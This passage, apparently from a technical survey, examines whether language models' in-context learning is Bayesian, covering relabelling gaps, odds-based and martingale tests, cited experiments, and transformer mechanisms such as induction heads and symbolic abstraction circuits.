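Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 symbols in the test sequences without signalling the change to the network. Both the network and the Bayesian predictor kept using the old table, which now mixed up suits and ranks. With the original symbols, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss (compared with a predictor that knows the source) shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. With shuffled symbols, its theoretical limit in one setting is 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits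 and the transformer's was 2.309.

This sensitivity to relabelling is very large, but almost all of it is correct given the training prior. That prior gives the shuffled table zero probability, so no amount of evidence could lead a Bayesian predictor to adopt it. Comparing the transformer with the exact answer shows that it fails because the prior does not match the test. Without that comparison, its results could be mistaken for an inability to learn from context.

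Another version of the task uses two suits, eight ranks and 16 symbols, and draws a new table at random for every sequence, which makes the prior symmetric. The correct predictor is then equivariant and must infer from the sequence which symbols belong together.

| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.0378 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
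| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.1430 and 0.1335 |

The eight-layer networks, which also had more training, are within about 0.002 bits of the exact predictor, so their equivariance gap at that point can be no larger than this. The two-layer networks could in principle depend much more on the symbols, but their loss is close to that of a predictor that ignores the pairs, so most of their error probably comes from missing the structure.

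Transformers can therefore learn to treat names almost exactly alike, given a symmetric prior, enough layers and enough training. Using attention does not make label dependence inevitable in TabPFN, although TabPFN's prior is far more complicated than a set of hidden suits and ranks.

### Coin flips in language models

A general-purpose language model has already learned something about coins, so the "correct" answer in these tests depends on a prior that the experimenters have chosen. They could still easily measure the relabelling gap by giving the model a record of flips, swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout, and checking whether the two probabilities also swap. The main recent studies of this kind do not report that comparison.

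Gupta and colleagues asked models about a coin flip in 50 different wordings, but always called the outcomes heads and tails. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips, which could be a reasonable prior if people write about heads more often.

Another of their results is harder to explain in this way. When told how often the coin lands on heads, the models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated figure. Anyone who believes that a coin lands on heads 30 per cent of the time should give heads a probability of 0.3, whatever their prior over its bias. To defend the models' answers as Bayesian, one would have to assume that the models treated the statement as unreliable. Including actual flips in the prompt worked much better. Three flips were enough for a clear improvement, although the match was still imperfect after 100.

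Gupta and colleagues fit the predictions more closely by assuming that models gradually discount older flips. Discounting departs from the standard rule for a coin with a fixed bias, but it treats heads and tails alike, so it could not cause a relabelling gap by itself. It would make an initial preference for heads fade sooner, because it applies to the prior's imaginary counts as well as the old flips.

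In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 flips from coins that land on heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. They compared the models' predictions with those from a flat prior, which is Anna's rule. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half. Larger models separated the coins more clearly but often predicted values near 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was much closer to one half.

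The choice of a flat prior does not fully explain this overshooting. With any symmetric Beta prior, the predicted probability of heads lies between one half and the observed frequency, so after 75 heads in 100 flips it cannot exceed 0.75. A prior concentrated on strongly biased coins, such as one that allows only biases of 0.1 and 0.9, could give a higher prediction, but it seems more likely that the larger models update too strongly.

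Samanta and colleagues also kept the names heads and tails. But a coin that lands on heads 25 per cent of the time is a 75 per cent coin with the names swapped, so their data contain most of what a relabelling test needs. Comparing the probability of heads for one coin with the probability of tails for the other would estimate the average gap.

Samanta and colleagues did vary the lettered answer options. They asked each question once for every assignment of outcomes to positions and combined the results. This removes much of the error due to letters and positions, for the same reason that averaging works for class numbers, so the overshooting is unlikely to be a preference for a letter. However, the combined figures don't show how large any such preference was.

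In another task, a model had to infer a person's taste from film ratings. Samanta and colleagues replaced the titles and genres with neutral codes so that the model could not use prior knowledge of the films. However, a single set of codes does not show whether another set would have given the same answers. The exact predictor also had the full distribution of ratings for each type of person, while the models had only averages, so some of the difference between their results comes from this unequal information.

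Filbry and colleagues removed more of the meaning from their problems. For each protein problem, a language model invented new names for the classes, attributes and experiments, and a program drew new probabilities to connect them. The prompt stated the prior and the likelihoods, so a model did not need to rely on its own. Each problem had one set of names, and the study compared a model's answer with the exact posterior, not with its answer to another version of the same problem.

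Where the models with reasoning came close to the exact posterior, their answers could not have depended much on which invented word named which class. The larger errors of models without reasoning may have come partly from the names and partly from poor arithmetic. Rerunning each problem with the class names swapped would help separate these two causes.

### When a language model writes the Bayesian model

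Large Language Bayes, a method Domke proposed in 2025, uses a language model to write candidate statistical programs. It then averages the programs' answers, giving more weight to programs that make the data more probable.

Xu found that this method can give one statistical model different weights when the model is written in two equivalent forms. The discrepancy can be larger in bigger problems. Under the published procedure, the ratio of the weights rose from 1.9 for the eight schools to 8.9 for a synthetic problem with 64 groups. A rival model that the eight-schools data support only about half as well could therefore receive more weight than the better one.

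The surface form also depends on which language model writes the program. Xu collected 360 programs from six language models and found that the share written in one of the two standard forms ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models, with each model consistent in its own usage. Two users with the same data and candidate models could therefore get different answers because they used different language models.

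Xu's remedy is to generate equivalent forms of each program, check them mathematically and keep the one with the highest score. This works because each score is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, so the highest is the closest to the true value. When a classifier gives different answers under two numberings, there is no similar way to tell which answer is better, so the remedy is to average them.

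## Telling an asymmetric prior from a faulty computation

When experimenters train a network on data from a symmetric prior, they can count any relabelling gap as an error. Nobody chose a general-purpose language model's prior, and it can't be read directly from the training text. If such a model does worse with swapped labels, a defender of the Bayesian account can nearly always propose a prior under which the result is correct. Testing that defence requires evidence that could count against it.

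### Every distribution over texts is Bayesian about itself

A language model gives every text a probability, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Suppose each complete text is a hypothesis, and its prior is the probability the model gives it. The likelihood of a prompt is 1 if the text begins with the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then removes the texts that begin differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the posterior predictive is exactly the model's next-token prediction.

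This construction works for any language model, even one with random weights. Calling a model Bayesian therefore rules nothing out until someone restricts the prior and likelihood, and calling it non-Bayesian means only that its predictions don't fit a particular stated Bayesian model. The same construction accommodates every relabelling gap without explaining it, since the prior over texts can favour texts with the usual labels.

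The construction doesn't cover probabilities a model gives in answer to separate questions. A model might give an event a probability of 70 per cent in one conversation and its opposite 50 per cent in another, and no prior produces both figures. Filbry and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a precondition for comparing a model's stated beliefs with a Bayesian posterior.

One useful restriction on the likelihood is to treat the examples as independent given the task, in which case their order cannot matter. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that if the distribution of an infinite sequence is exchangeable, meaning that it doesn't depend on order, the examples behave as if they were independent given some hidden variable. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) restricts the prior by tying the prior log odds of each hypothesis to a measure of its complexity, so the prior can't be chosen freely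 for every hypothesis.

### Four explanations of a gap

A language model can do better on a prompt than on a relabelled version of it for four main reasons, several of which may apply at once.

| Explanation | Is the gap justified? | Effect of more examples | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric prior | Yes, if the training text supports the prior | The gap in probability shrinks | Invented labels, which should have a symmetric prior |
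| Unresolved code | Yes | The gap shrinks as the examples reveal the code | The same prompt with a dictionary for the code |
| Prompt unlike the training data | Not necessarily | Unclear | A network trained on such prompts |
| Leakage | No | Unclear | A task with a known symmetric prior and likelihood |

The third explanation matters because training penalises an error in proportion to how often it occurs. If one training prompt in 10,000 has swapped labels, one extra bit of loss on each of those prompts raises the average loss by only 0.0001 bits. A network can therefore be almost exactly Bayesian on ordinary prompts without learning the Bayesian answer to swapped ones.

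*A Research Question*, an online research note, gives an example in which each training sequence contains two symbols, and the first makes up either two thirds or one third of the sequence on average. The test sequence contains equal shares of both. The exact Bayesian odds of the "two thirds" hypothesis double each time the first symbol appears and halve each time the second appears. In a long random sequence, one symbol has usually appeared several more times than the other, so the Bayesian prediction is usually close to 2/3 or 1/3. Predicting 1/2 would lower the log loss by about 0.085 bits per symbol.

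A trained network might follow the Bayesian prediction, find the better one, or do much worse. Long balanced sequences are so rare in training that the training loss hardly distinguishes these possibilities. When Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols in their test sequences, the transformer stayed close to the Bayesian predictor even though its prior excluded the shuffled table. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a language model will do with swapped labels.

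An error on an unfamiliar prompt still counts as leakage if it depends on the names in a way the stated model doesn't justify. But more varied training might remove the error, so it would not be evidence of a fixed limit of the network.

### A test based on odds

An asymmetric prior has a recognisable effect when the labels have only two possible readings. Suppose the prior odds are 9:1 in favour of the usual reading, and each example favours the reading it fits by a factor of 3. With the usual labels, four examples raise the odds for the usual reading to 9 × 81 = 729 to 1. With swapped labels, the odds for the swapped reading start at 1:9, and four examples raise them to 81/9 = 9 to 1. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the odds start even.

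| Number of examples | Odds of the correct reading, usual labels | Arbitrary labels | Swapped labels | Usual odds divided by swapped odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:1 | 1:1 | 1:9 | 81 |
| 2 | 81:1 | 9:1 | 1:1 | 81 |
| 4 | 729:1 | 81:1 | 9:1 | 81 |
| 8 | 59,049:1 | 6,561:1 | 729:1 | 81 |

The last column never changes. In logarithms, with n examples,

log odds with usual labels = n log 3 + log 9

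log odds with swapped labels = n log 3 − log 9

The difference is 2 log 9, or log 81, for every n. On a graph of log odds against the number of examples, the two conditions are parallel lines, with arbitrary labels halfway between them. A swapped prompt always needs four more examples than an ordinary one to reach the same odds.

The gap in probability falls from 0.80 with no examples to 0.10 with four and 0.001 with eight, so the prior's effect seems to disappear on a graph of probability or accuracy, even though its contribution to the log odds is constant.

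A test at a single prompt length cannot distinguish a strong prior from slow updating. Even odds after two swapped examples could come from prior odds of 9:1 for the original labels, with each example shifting the odds by a factor of 3, but also from 81:1 and a factor of 9, or 4:1 and a factor of 2. Krishna Kumar attributes small models' failure to follow swapped labels to a dominant prior, but weak updating could produce the same failure.

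The test is stronger if each quantity comes from a separate experiment. A prompt without examples gives the prior odds, and prompts with arbitrary labels give the factor per example. Together they predict the whole curve for swapped labels without fitting any more parameters. If the model updates by a factor of 3 per example with "foo" and "bar" but only 2 with swapped labels, a prior over two readings can't be the full explanation.

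Economists have long used a similar test on people. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes a model introduced by Grether in 1980, in which

log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

Bayes' rule sets both weights, α on the evidence and β on the prior, to 1. An α below 1 means a person under-reacts to evidence, and a β below 1 means they neglect the prior. For a language model, one could estimate α separately for usual and swapped labels and check whether the two values agree.

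*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses a popular alternative, the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. This correlation rose with model size and benchmark performance across five model families. But the measure is less suitable here because it cannot detect slow updating. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

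Passing the odds test doesn't prove that a prior caused the gap. Suppose a network reads the examples correctly, but its last step adds a fixed bonus of log 9 to whichever answer uses the label words in their usual sense. It would give the same answers as a Bayesian model with prior odds of 9:1. If we have only the answers, our one possible objection to the bonus is that the training text doesn't support a prior of that size.

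A fixed preference for one token, such as "positive", is easier to separate. In a balanced test, averaging the log odds over both kinds of review cancels the token preference and leaves the preference for a reading.

### Why an exact Bayesian model can fail the test

A Bayesian model with two readings and equally informative examples gives parallel lines, but other Bayesian models give different results. Suppose the usual reading has a prior probability of 0.90, of which 0.10 belongs to careless labellers, who use the words in their usual sense but choose the right one only 60 per cent of the time. The other labellers, including those who swap the words, follow their own reading 75 per cent of the time.

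Each swapped example is then three times as probable under the swapped reading as under a careful usual reading (0.75 against 0.25), but less than twice as probable as under a careless usual reading (0.75 against 0.40). As swapped examples accumulate, carelessness becomes the main rival explanation, and each further example adds less evidence for the swapped reading. Evidence from examples with the usual labels slows little. The ratio of the two odds therefore rises from 81 with no examples to 122 after four and 416 after eight, even though every calculation follows Bayes' rule exactly.

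A slower update with swapped labels therefore does not establish leakage. If the careless-labeller explanation is right, adding a statement to the prompt that somebody checked every label should bring the two update rates closer together, provided the model treats the statement as true.

The test can also fail because a language model predicts labels, whereas the odds in the table concern readings. If labels follow the correct reading 75 per cent of the time, the probability of the expected label can never exceed 0.75. After four examples, that probability is 0.749 with usual labels and 0.70 with swapped ones. The ratio between the two label odds falls from 5.4 with no examples to 1.3, while the ratio for the readings stays at 81. Researchers have to estimate the noise and correct for it, which becomes difficult near the limit. Measuring 0.745 instead of 0.749 would reduce the estimated odds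 of the usual reading from about 700:1 to 99:1.

Averaging over prompts causes a subtler problem. Suppose half the prompts have even prior odds, the other half have odds of 81:1 for the usual reading, and each example multiplies the odds for the correct reading by 3 in every prompt. If a researcher averages the probabilities first and then converts the averages to odds, the average factor per example over the first four examples appears to be 2.7 with the usual labels and 1.7 with swapped ones. The averaging creates this entire difference. Calculating log odds for each prompt before averaging avoids it.

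### What published fits can show

Bigelow and colleagues fitted an equation of the same kind, in which α (unrelated to Grether's α) discounts later examples. If the prior odds are 9:1 against the swapped reading and the first swapped example shifts them by a factor of 3, two examples make the odds even and four bring them to 9:1 in favour when there is no discount. With α = 0.5, the same shifts take four and 16 examples.

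The discount doesn't change the ratio of the two odds if it and the strength of the evidence are the same for usual and swapped labels. The ratio is then still 81 at any given number of examples. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation only to swapped examples in their label experiment, so they did not test whether usual labels have the same values. They also fitted average behaviour, which could make updating look slower than it is on individual prompts.

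The steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues come closer to testing a prior directly. Steering adds a vector to a network's internal activations to make some behaviour more likely. They argue that this changes the prior, so it should shift the log odds by the same amount whatever the number of examples. Across five tasks in which examples gave Llama 3.1 8B an unusual persona, an equation with this constant shift predicted held-out behaviour with an average correlation of 0.98. The equation failed when the steering was very strong. The results are consistent with prior and evidence being separate, but steering changes the computation, so they also illustrate that a change in computation can look exactly like a change of prior.

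Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes' rule. In its two-task form, the probability of the demonstrated answer after n examples is

(P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the answer's probabilities under the correct task and its rival, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of those tasks. K measures how efficiently the model uses examples, so K = 0.5 means that two examples count as one. With K = 1, the formula is the ordinary posterior predictive, and it gives the 0.70 calculated above for four swapped examples with P₊ = 0.75, P₋ = 0.25 and prior odds of 1:9.

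Arora and colleagues compared this law with three curves that don't assume Bayesian inference. They trained small networks on the kind of artificial language that Xie and colleagues used, and tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the typical error of each fit as a fraction of the average probability.

| Law | Small networks, fitted to all points | Small networks, predicted from the first 5 per cent | Instruction-tuned models |
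|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning, and the priors it recovered for the small networks were roughly uniform, as they should have been. On the instruction-tuned models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. So Arora and colleagues claim only that the behaviour of language models is compatible with their being Bayesian, not that they have proved it.

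The law is useful for studying relabelling mainly because all tasks share one value of K. If swapped labels required a smaller K than usual ones, different priors alone would not explain the gap. Arora and colleagues did not fit the law to swapped labels, but they made a related comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. Instruction tuning may similarly strengthen the prior for the usual meanings of labels, and fitting the law to swapped labels could test this.

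In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) explain changed labels with a different Bayesian model. They use a Beta prior, like Anna's and Tom's, for how often each label occurs in a given context (or a Dirichlet prior for more than two labels). In one example, the familiar label starts with an imaginary count of 0.3 and its replacement with 0.01, so the replacement's starting probability is 0.032. Three examples with the replacement label raise this to 3.01/3.31 = 0.909. If the counts are 3 and 0.1 instead, the starting probability is the same, but three examples raise it only to 0.508.

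Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models adapt faster because they spread their knowledge over more labels, which leaves any two labels with smaller counts. They chose the counts to illustrate this and did not estimate them from a model, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Their model also fails the parallel-lines test. Before any examples, the odds of the correct label are 30:1 if it is the familiar one and 1:30 if it is the replacement, so the ratio between them is 900. After three examples the ratio falls to 33 with the small counts and 58 with the large ones, and with more examples it approaches 30. The ratio changes because each example adjusts an estimated frequency instead of multiplying the odds between two fixed readings.

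So the ratio stays constant in the model with two readings, rises in the model with careless labellers and falls in the model with a Beta prior. The odds test can reject any one of these models, and can reject all three if their parameters come from separate experiments. It can't reject every Bayesian model, because some Bayesian model always reproduces the network's behaviour exactly.

### The parallel dispute over the order of examples

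Researchers have had a similar argument about whether language models are Bayesian when the order of the examples should not matter. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the same data, the forecast for the next outcome must equal the forecast for any later one:

p(next outcome is z | data) = p(outcome k steps ahead is z | data)

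Their example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict patient 51's result immediately, or simulate results for other patients first. Simulated results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the prediction.

The test ran models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 on coin-like outcomes, numbers from a bell curve and an artificial medical task. After seeing 50 coin-like outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more but departed from the Bayesian range more often when they generated 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

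This conclusion hardly depends on the prior. With 50 observations, replacing a flat Beta(1, 1) prior with an asymmetric Beta(1, 11) prior changed the permitted range by about 0.0001. This is a major advantage over relabelling tests, where the main dispute is about the prior.

For the same reason, the martingale test cannot show whether a predictor's forecasts depend on the labels. Tom, whose prior is Beta(8, 2), gives heads a probability of 0.80. After one toss, his forecast would be 9/11 if the coin landed heads and 8/11 if it landed tails. Weighted by 0.80 and 0.20, these average 0.80, so he passes the test even though swapping the names changes his forecasts. A predictor that squares Anna's odds treats heads and tails alike but fails the test. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 0.80, but its expected forecast after another toss is 0.82.

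In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a milder failure on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question repeatedly, and its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it. They also don't guarantee a good prior, since a model can settle on an answer that depends on the option letters.

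Chlon and colleagues accept that language models violate exchangeability but argue that the important question is how much log loss the violations cost. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over all the orders considered. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where

J = expected value, for y drawn from b, of [log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)]

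The left side is the expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen order. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging the predictions, and J is the loss that averaging removes. J is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. The identity holds because b is the same for every order, so the terms that involve only b match on both sides.

After 256 observations from sources with two or four symbols, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an extra loss of 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction. These figures include the effect of the small floor that Chlon and colleagues added to the models' probabilities. Results were worse with shorter prompts. With four symbols and four observations, the 7B model's predictions were still 0.116 bits from the Bayesian answer after averaging over orders.

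### What carries over to relabelling

The same identity works for relabelling if the correct prediction is equivariant. Each g is now a relabelling, and we translate the model's answers back before averaging them. J becomes the average extra loss from using one set of names, which is the equivariance gap of Arbel and colleagues. J is a good measure of leakage for invented labels or shuffled class numbers.

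The relabelling gap doesn't measure a model's error when the labels are "positive" and "negative", because the Bayesian prediction also changes when the labels are swapped. In the original film-review example, the Bayesian prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on the usual prompt and 0.60 on the swapped one. A model that gave it 0.75 both times would have no relabelling gap, but it would lose an expected 0.10 bits on the usual prompt and 0.08 bits on the swapped one, relative to the Bayesian prediction. We can measure the model's error only by comparing its prediction on each prompt with the Bayesian prediction for that prompt, which requires a stated prior.

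Training text probably also contains many different orders of examples, because the order is often arbitrary, but swapped labels are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 has swapped labels, an average extra loss of 0.02 bits over all prompts is compatible with an average extra loss of up to 200 bits on the swapped ones. Good performance on ordinary text is therefore almost no evidence about performance after a swap.

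Sensitivity to relabelling has no fix as simple as the one for sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without any information about position, and the models' predictions were the same for every order to within rounding error. The equivalent for relabelling is the lexinvariant model of Huang and colleagues, which starts every prompt with no information about what any word means.

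A low average loss can also hide large errors on particular prompts. Suppose a model matches the Bayesian answer on 99 prompts out of 100, but on the last one gives the likely outcome a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.90. That error adds 2.5 bits to the loss on that prompt but only 0.025 bits to the average, which is within the range that Chlon and colleagues found for Qwen2.5. Nothing in their results suggests that the Qwen models behave like this, but the average can't rule it out.

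They prove a fairly loose limit on how far predictions can vary. An average loss of 0.020 bits guarantees only that the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two orders is no more than 0.17 in probability. In their test on MMLU, averaging 16 orders improved the log loss by just 0.0023 nats. Yet of the 359 questions that the averaged predictions got wrong, the model answered 40 correctly in at least one order. This variation makes little difference to someone compressing a long text, but it can matter to a user with one important question, who sees the answer from only one order and one set of names.

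### Separating beliefs from their use

If answers alone can't distinguish a prior from a fixed bonus in the last step, evidence from inside the network may help. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights after observing a user's earlier choices. One was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' true preferred flights. On the main test set, the first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent.

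To find the cause, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user, then applied the exact decision rule to those beliefs. The Bayesian-trained model's own recommendations were about as good as the ones the rule produced from its decoded beliefs. The other model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use, so part of its error arose after it had formed its beliefs. Replacing its beliefs with those of the Bayesian-trained model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's.

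A similar experiment could use a probe to decode the probability a model assigns to the labels in a prompt having their usual meanings. If this probability differed between the usual and swapped prompts by the amount that the prior implies, and the answers followed from it, a prior would be the better explanation. If the probability correctly reflected the swap but the answers still favoured the usual label, the fault would lie in a later step. Probes can miss information or find information that the model doesn't use, so the experiment would also have to change the probability inside the model and check that the answers change with it.

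*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that the middle layers of Pythia and Llama models represented the correct answer, but later layers overrode it with labels from misleading examples. The paper argues that no Bayesian posterior, under any prior, would compute the correct answer and then discard it. This goes too far, because Bayes' rule specifies the final prediction and not the steps that lead to it. A network classifying reviews could first work out the usual label and then replace it with the one that the examples support. If the examples swapped the labels, its middle layers would represent a positive review as "positive" and its output would be "negative", which is the correct Bayesian answer once there are enough examples.

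## How token identity enters the network's computation

A transformer uses a token's identity only in the table of vectors it reads at the input and the table it uses at the output. The layers in between apply the same operations to a vector whichever token it came from. Any dependence on names must therefore come from the learned numbers in those tables and how the other weights transform them.

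### From token to vector and back

The input table, called the embedding table, has one row of numbers for each token. When "foo" occurs in a prompt, the network copies the row for "foo" into that position, and each layer then adds something to the vector there. An attention head scores pairs of positions by comparing their vectors, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. At the end, the network compares the vector at the last position with every row of the output table to give each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

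Suppose the last vector is (2, 1), and the output rows are (1, 0) for "foo" and (0, 1) for "bar". The logits are then 2 and 1, so if these are the only options, "foo" has a probability of 0.73. If we swap the two words in the prompt and also swap their rows in both tables, the network receives the same vectors as before, and its last vector is again (2, 1). But the row (1, 0) now belongs to "bar", so "bar" has the probability of 0.73.

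Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this as a lemma for any permutation π of the vocabulary. If θ is the network's weights and θ′ is the same weights with the rows of both tables permuted by π, then

p_θ(next | prompt) = p_θ′(π(next) | π(prompt))

The lemma applies to ordinary transformers, including their feed-forward layers. D'Angelo and colleagues separately prove a similar result for their simplified transformer, which has no such layers. The lemma also means that exchanging "foo" and "bar" in a prompt has the same effect as leaving the prompt alone and exchanging their rows, apart from the names in the output. The relabelling gap therefore measures how much a prediction depends on which token has which row. The rows must differ for the network to tell the tokens apart, but a gap appears only if the other weights also use that difference to favour one token.

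### Training on symmetric data

Under ideal conditions, training never gives the network a reason to favour a token. D'Angelo and colleagues prove this for their simplified transformer when the data have label symmetry, so that renaming tokens doesn't change the probability of a sequence. Let L(θ) be the expected loss and σθ the weights rearranged to match a renaming σ. Because renamed data are equally probable,

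L(σθ) = L(θ)

Training follows the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Differentiating the equation gives

∇L(σθ) = σ∇L(θ)

If the weights start out symmetric, σθ equals θ, so σ∇L(θ) equals ∇L(θ). The gradient is then symmetric too, and a step along it keeps the weights symmetric. Setting all the attention and output weights to zero is one such starting point.

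Symmetry under relabelling restricts what an attention head can compute. A head's rule for comparing tokens is a matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Symmetry leaves only two free values in this matrix, one for comparing a token with itself and one for comparing two different tokens. Only the difference between these values affects the weights that the head computes from its scores. The head can therefore detect whether two tokens are the same, but not which tokens they are.

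*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same argument to reduce the training of a two-layer network to eight numbers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a version for data in which some tokens belong together, as France and Paris do. Only renamings that preserve these pairs are symmetries of the data, so the weights may also contain a map from each token to its partner. In real text, each stable association between words, and each difference in how they are used, leaves fewer renamings as symmetries and allows the network to treat the words differently.

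These associations also slow the learning of mechanisms that read pairings from the prompt. In the simplified setting of *Invariant Learning Dynamics*, the network first memorises the usual partners. After that, the gradient for the in-context mechanism shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, where r is the share of rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If both are 10 per cent, the fraction is 0.19. Repetition has the opposite effect, since a pair that occurs three times in a prompt roughly triples the gradient when most of the prompt is irrelevant. An exact Bayesian predictor would have no such delay, so a network that stops training early could rely on familiar associations more than its data justify.

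Ordinary networks also violate the condition on the starting weights, because they start with random rows for each token. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) proves that if a training procedure respects a symmetry and the distribution of starting weights shares it, so does the distribution of trained weights. If the data are also symmetric, as many training runs should favour "foo" over "bar" as the reverse, but any single run may favour one of them. Such chance preferences would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that Llama models of different sizes, trained on the same text, did not share a preference for one answer letter.

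It is less clear how much of the initial asymmetry survives training. In the experiments of *Invariant Learning Dynamics*, randomly initialised weights moved towards the symmetric form, but the proof covers only networks that start in that form. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer that also learned to match tokens by equality, with a vocabulary of only five tokens. By contrast, TabPFN's predictions still depended on how the classes were numbered after long training on symmetric tables.

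### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that does not depend on token names is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. In the sequence "k r m k r t k", "r" has followed "k" twice, so "r" is a good guess for the next token. The mechanism needs two layers. In the first, a head copies the previous token into each position, so both "r" positions also record that "k" came before. In the second, a head compares the current token, "k", with these copies, gives most weight to the positions that match, and copies the tokens found there. Since the comparisons only test whether tokens are equal, renaming the letters changes only the name of the answer.

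D'Angelo and colleagues show that if the network's attention is not perfectly sharp, partial matches also contribute in such a circuit, which helps when the exact context is rare. They also show that a marker at the start of the sequence can add the same imaginary count to every token, which gives the prediction for a symmetric Dirichlet prior. Networks trained on data from such a prior came close to the exact Bayesian predictions. Such a circuit can therefore perform Bayesian inference with a symmetric prior without representing a list of hypotheses.

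But this simple kind of induction head works only on literal repetition, and the film-review prompt does not repeat any review. Most tasks require the network to recognise a pattern whose parts are new each time.

### A circuit for abstract patterns

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied one of the simplest tasks of this kind. Each example has three tokens in the pattern ABA, as in "lamp river lamp", or ABB, as in "lamp river river". The model sees two examples with the same pattern, then the first two tokens of a third, such as "stone paper", and has to supply the last token. The tokens are random English ones and the examples share none of them, so their meanings don't help. Llama 3 70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

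Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads detect that the third token of "lamp river lamp" is the same as the first, and record this as a role, A, instead of as the word "lamp". In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of roles to predict that the next one is also A. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the token with role A in the unfinished example, "stone", and output it.

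They tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another. The prompts have to be chosen carefully, so that copying a rule and copying a word lead to different answers. In simplified form, with one complete example each, a pair might be:

| Prompt | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| lamp river lamp, stone paper … | ABA | stone |
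| river lamp lamp, paper stone … | ABB | stone |

Both examples end in "lamp", and both correct answers are "stone". If a head's output on the second prompt carries only the word "stone", patching it into the first prompt leaves the answer unchanged. If it carries the rule ABB, the answer to the first prompt should change to "paper". A head's score is how much patching raises the logit of "paper" relative to that of "stone". To test whether retrieval heads carry a particular word, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example.

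The high-scoring heads appeared in the predicted layers and positions. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any group, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when they removed almost all the heads. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of 0.13 between the two scores.

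However, the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads were not fully independent of token identity. They were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat more similar when the token was the same. Because the tokens were arbitrary, this information about their identity does not help with the task. It could cause implementation-level leakage, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it changed any answers.

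### How more examples strengthen the circuit

Llama 3 70B solves this task almost perfectly after two examples, which makes it hard to see what the examples contribute. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used smaller models that need more examples. On ABA patterns, Gemma 2 2B was right 17 per cent of the time after one example, and its accuracy across both patterns reached about 99 per cent after ten.

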